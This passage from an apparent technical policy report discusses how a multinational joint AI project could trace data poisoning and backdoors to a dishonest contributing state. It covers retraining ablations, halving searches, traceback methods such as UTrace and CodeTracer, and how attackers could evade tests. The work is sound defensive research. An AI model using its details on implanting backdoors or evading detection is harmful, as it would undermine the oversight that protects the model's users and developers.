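Confirming a flag on F takes the least compute if the testers retrain only the full-data model and the model without F, using new seeds. At 18 runs per arm, this takes 36 runs, compared with 162 for the original test. The testers should judge F on the new runs alone, because they picked it for its extreme result in the old ones.

Rerunning the test with new random seeds clears states that were flagged by chance, but not honest states whose data really do change the model. In the last row of the table, the test flags 60 guilty states and 490 honest ones. About 61 of the honest states are flagged by chance, and the other 429 have real effects on the model. If the new runs confirm 90% of real effects, 54 guilty states and 386 honest ones remain flagged, and the chance that a flagged state is guilty rises only from 11% to 12%.

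The replacement control is more informative. If swapping in comparable text cleared 95% of those honest states and none of the guilty ones, about 19 honest states would remain, and each remaining state would have a 74% chance of being guilty. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the control can't clear a state whose newspapers honestly take its side in a dispute. To be more certain, the testers have to find the documents that caused the flagged result.

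### Narrowing the search

If the testers know F's trigger and it is a fixed phrase, a text search will find the 250 documents in minutes. They need more training runs only when they can't search for the poison directly, for example because the trigger is a topic or the text looks harmless.

Lin and colleagues showed how such a search can narrow in stages. They divided 307,159 book reviewers into 308 groups of up to 1,000 by when each person first posted a review. Then they poisoned the reviews of 15 people, ten in one group and five in another. For each training run, they picked groups at random and then reviewers at random within those groups. A first regression estimated the effect of each group, and a second estimated the effect of each reviewer in the groups flagged by the first.

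Both regressions used the same trained models. With 1,588 of them, the method found about 60% of the poisoned reviewers and flagged almost no others. With the same number of models, a search over all the reviewers at once found none of the poisoned ones.

A joint project could divide each state's contribution into blocks and leave out random blocks as well as random states. The runs used to flag a state would then already provide some evidence about which part of its data to examine.

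Otherwise the testers can search F's contribution by repeated halving. They add each half to the same trusted base and see which of the two models learns the backdoor, then split that half again. F supplied 32.5 billion tokens, so 15 halvings leave

$$\frac{32.5\times10^{9}}{2^{15}} \approx 1 \text{ million tokens}$$

This is roughly 590 documents at about 1,680 tokens each, the average length of the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used. One person would need about 50 hours to read them. The search takes 30 runs, which would need about 7.5% of the joint run's compute with 600-million-parameter models and a base of 12 billion tokens.

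Training on both halves at every step takes twice as much compute as training on one, but it shows testers when the search has failed. If both models learn the backdoor, each half contains enough poison to implant it, and the testers have to keep searching both. If neither does, the split has left too few poisoned documents in each half to implant it.

For F this would probably happen almost at once. If F scattered its 250 documents at random, each half would contain about 125, which may or may not be enough, and each quarter about 62, which almost certainly isn't. Halving works only if the poison is concentrated in one part of the data, so the testers should split the data by origin, such as website, ministry or delivery date, rather than at random. A careful state would spread its documents across all of these, so the search is better at catching someone who poisoned one of F's sources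 without F's knowledge, which is worth finding out before anyone accuses F.

Sabotage spread evenly across the documents is no easier to locate. Each time the testers halve the set of documents, the effect also halves, so the runs needed per arm rise from 18 to 72 and then 288. After one or two halvings, the testers would do better to rank the remaining documents with an approximate attribution method and read the highest-ranked ones first.

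Readers may also find nothing, since the poison in the experiments by Draganov and colleagues looked like ordinary short answers. If they find suspicious documents, the testers should remove only those and retrain, but the backdoor may well survive. In *Potion* (2024), when defenders knew only some of the poison, full retraining without the known part repaired just 41% of the damage, because the undiscovered examples reintroduced the trigger. In F's case, readers would have to find at least 150 of the 250 documents to leave no more than 100, a number that has failed to create a backdoor in tests.

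### When the misbehaviour has already been seen

If a user has caught the joint model misbehaving and kept the prompt, the testers don't need to guess the trigger. They can run that prompt on every ablation model they have already trained, including those that leave out random groups, with almost no extra compute.

A flag is also more likely to be correct if the members are sure that exactly one of the eight states planted the behaviour, because each state then starts with a 12.5% chance of guilt instead of 2%. With 90% sensitivity and the same false-alarm rate of 0.625%, a flagged state would be guilty about 95% of the time.

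Monitoring can help catch such a prompt. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, repeatedly nudge a model's parameters and record how its loss changes on a new input and on a small set of trusted examples. The losses tend to rise and fall together when the input is normal, but the loss on a response driven by a backdoor moves separately. On language models, the method scored at least 0.98 at separating the two cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It needs neither the trigger nor the training data.

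The ablation models may be too small to reproduce what the joint model did. In that case the testers need a method that works on the joint model itself. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Traceback of Data Poisoning Attacks in Neural Networks*, built one, known as Poison Forensics, for image and malware classifiers. It starts from a single wrong prediction and clears innocent data step by step:

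1. The program estimates how each training example affected the model's parameters, and sorts the examples into two clusters on that basis.
2. It makes the model approximately unlearn one cluster.
3. If the model is still at least as confident in the wrong prediction, that cluster is innocent and the program sets it aside.
4. It splits the remaining examples again, and stops when it can clear no more.

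With x and y as the input and the wrong answer, F as the original model and F⁻ as the model after unlearning, a cluster is innocent if

$$\ell(F(x), y) \ge \ell(F^{-}(x), y)$$

where ℓ is the loss. In one test the loss was 0.09 originally, 0.02 after unlearning an innocent cluster and 6.91 after unlearning the poison. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the examples that the method blamed were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poison. It also correctly recognised ordinary errors, and errors caused by doctored inputs, as not due to poisoning.

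The results don't carry over well to language models. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tried Poison Forensics on models that complete code, and it missed 17% to 89% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack. Their own method, CodeTracer, missed at most 3%. In CodeTracer, a language model describes the unsafe code a user reported, a search program picks the 500 training files most similar to it, and the language model reads each file to judge whether it does the same thing. Tracing one report cost about 33 cents.

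In one of these tests, CodeTracer also flagged 40 of 80,000 clean files. That is an error rate of only 0.05%, but there were just 20 poisoned files, so two thirds of the files it flagged were clean. This would matter less in a joint project than in a search for individual files, because the 40 clean files would probably be spread over several states, while the 20 poisoned ones would all come from one. The method relies on the poisoned data resembling the behaviour it causes, which isn't always the case.

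### Tracing the misbehaviour to a contributor

Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, trace a wrong prediction to whole contributors, which is closer to what a joint project needs. They save checkpoints during training and compare gradients. A training example is suspicious if it pushes the model's parameters in the same direction as the wrong prediction would. For contributor i with data D_i, the score is

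$$s_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top } k \text{ of } D_i}\ \sum_t \eta_t \cos\left(g_t(z),\, g_t(\hat z)\right)$$

Here g_t(z) is the gradient for training example z at checkpoint t, ẑ is the input together with its wrong answer, and η_t is the learning rate. Only the k most suspicious examples count, because averaging over all of a contributor's data would hide a small amount of poisoned data. On images, k = 32 worked well for several attacks.

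The researchers compared this with approximately unlearning one contributor's data at a time. They divided a set of small images among ten contributors and made one to four of them dishonest. The figures below show the share of dishonest contributors each method caught, with thresholds meant to flag honest ones 0.1% of the time.

| Attack | UTrace, one cheat | Unlearning, one cheat | UTrace, four cheats | Unlearning, four cheats |
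|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger, false labels | 99.8% | 100% | 95.5% | 100% |
| False labels for one kind of picture | 72% | 92% | 24% | 2% |
| Subtle changes to hit one chosen picture | 50% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden trigger, true labels | 35% | 79% | 0.2% | 9% |
| Trigger designed to defeat unlearning | 99.8% | 0.6% | 90% | 0.2% |

Unlearning one contributor at a time misses poison that F and G both hold, just as leaving out one at a time does. A gradient score doesn't depend on whether someone else holds a copy, so F and G would both look suspicious. But neither method did well against attackers who kept the true labels and altered the pictures only slightly.

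Another reason for caution is that the ten contributors had almost the same mix of pictures, while national contributions differ enormously. Comparing gradients may also work poorly on language models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports that gradient methods consistently did badly at finding poisoned instructions in a fine-tuned language model, even when given a prompt that set off the backdoor. A method based on the model's internal representations found nearly all of them. Rose and colleagues got better results on film reviews. In one test, UTrace caught 81% of the cheats, while unlearning caught 5%.

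Any method that starts from a report of misbehaviour also lets a dishonest state try to frame a rival. Rose et al. and Gao et al. both assume that the reports are honest. The testers should therefore reproduce the misbehaviour themselves on a verified copy of the joint model before tracing its source.

### Reading a clean result

A pass for all eight states is weak evidence that the joint model is safe. With the original illustrative inputs, and assuming that states act independently, the chance that at least one of them tampered falls only from 15% to 11%.

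Sensitivity matters most here, and the project can measure it by planting harmless triggers, though it would need many of them. If the testers traced three out of ten, they would estimate sensitivity at 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. The chance that a flagged state is guilty could then be anywhere from 18% to 68%.

Reporting a separate result for each kind of tampering also helps. The procedure might detect 90% of simple backdoors with fixed phrases but 5% of secret loyalties. If the chance of each was 2% beforehand, a clean result would lower the chance of a simple backdoor to 0.2% and the chance of a secret loyalty to 1.9%.

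### Who runs the test and who decides

Shan and colleagues assume that the model's owner or a trusted third party does the tracing, with full access to the model and its training data. In a joint project the owners are also the suspects, so the test could be run by a team drawn from all the members or by an outside body that they all accept. If training is deterministic, any state that doubted the result could repeat a run and check whether the run produced the same model.

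Banerjee and Aarne recommend government-led exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models. A joint project could hire such a company to plant the harmless triggers, so that the testers aren't looking for triggers they planted themselves.

Some states may not want rivals to read their data. Rose and colleagues designed UTrace for this situation, using servers that compute on data none of them can see. For an image classifier, preparation took between 374 and 1,372 hours on a fast local network, depending on how strong the protection was. Each trace then took less than four minutes. But keeping the data hidden also prevents people from reading the suspect documents, which would be the most convincing evidence the project could offer.

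The members should fix the thresholds, the list of behaviours and the rules for confirmation before they see any results. Otherwise the testers could try one analysis after another until one produced a flag. Twenty independent analyses, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.625%, would flag an honest state at least once about 12% of the time. Members could also push to raise the thresholds for an ally or lower them for a rival.

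How much the contributors should know is harder to settle. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) identifies dishonest participants by testing overlapping groups, and suggests showing everyone the group assignments for transparency. But states that knew the groups could place their poisoned data to exploit them. For example, if every group contains a dishonest participant, FedGT flags everybody. The attack in the last row of the table above also shows how completely a test can fail when attackers know it.

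A reasonable compromise is to publish the rules and thresholds but keep the groups, model sizes and planted triggers secret until the states have delivered their data. The project could first publish a cryptographic hash of the secret part, a short code that would no longer match the plan if anyone changed it. Afterwards it would reveal everything, so a flagged state could check that nobody had designed the test to target it.

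The testers should report probabilities and leave the decision to the members, who can act in stages. A 50% chance of guilt may justify holding back F's data during the confirmation runs, but it doesn't justify a public accusation.

### What excluding a contribution costs

Leaving out ordinary web text often does little harm to a model's performance. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without pages from sites that block AI companies' crawlers. Those pages made up about 8% of the tokens. The average score on ten general tests was 42.5 with the pages, 42.8 without them, and 42.6 when the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers. The models did lose some ability to handle facts from tables and lists, and further experiments showed a loss in medical knowledge.

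F's contribution is larger, at an eighth of the text, and a state can supply data that nobody else has. Without D's data, the joint model would lose most of its Finnish. The project already has an estimate of these losses from the models that were each trained without one state's data. If the members decide before the joint run begins, they also avoid paying for that run twice.

Excluding a contributor doesn't guarantee that its text is gone. Fan and colleagues looked for long passages that matched *New York Times* articles. They found them in 0.354% of the documents before removing the blocked sites and still found them in 0.267% afterwards, largely because other sites had republished the articles. If F's poisoned documents had spread in the same way, some would remain in the other states' contributions. The project should therefore search those contributions for copies of anything suspicious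 it found in F's data, and test the full-data model again without F.
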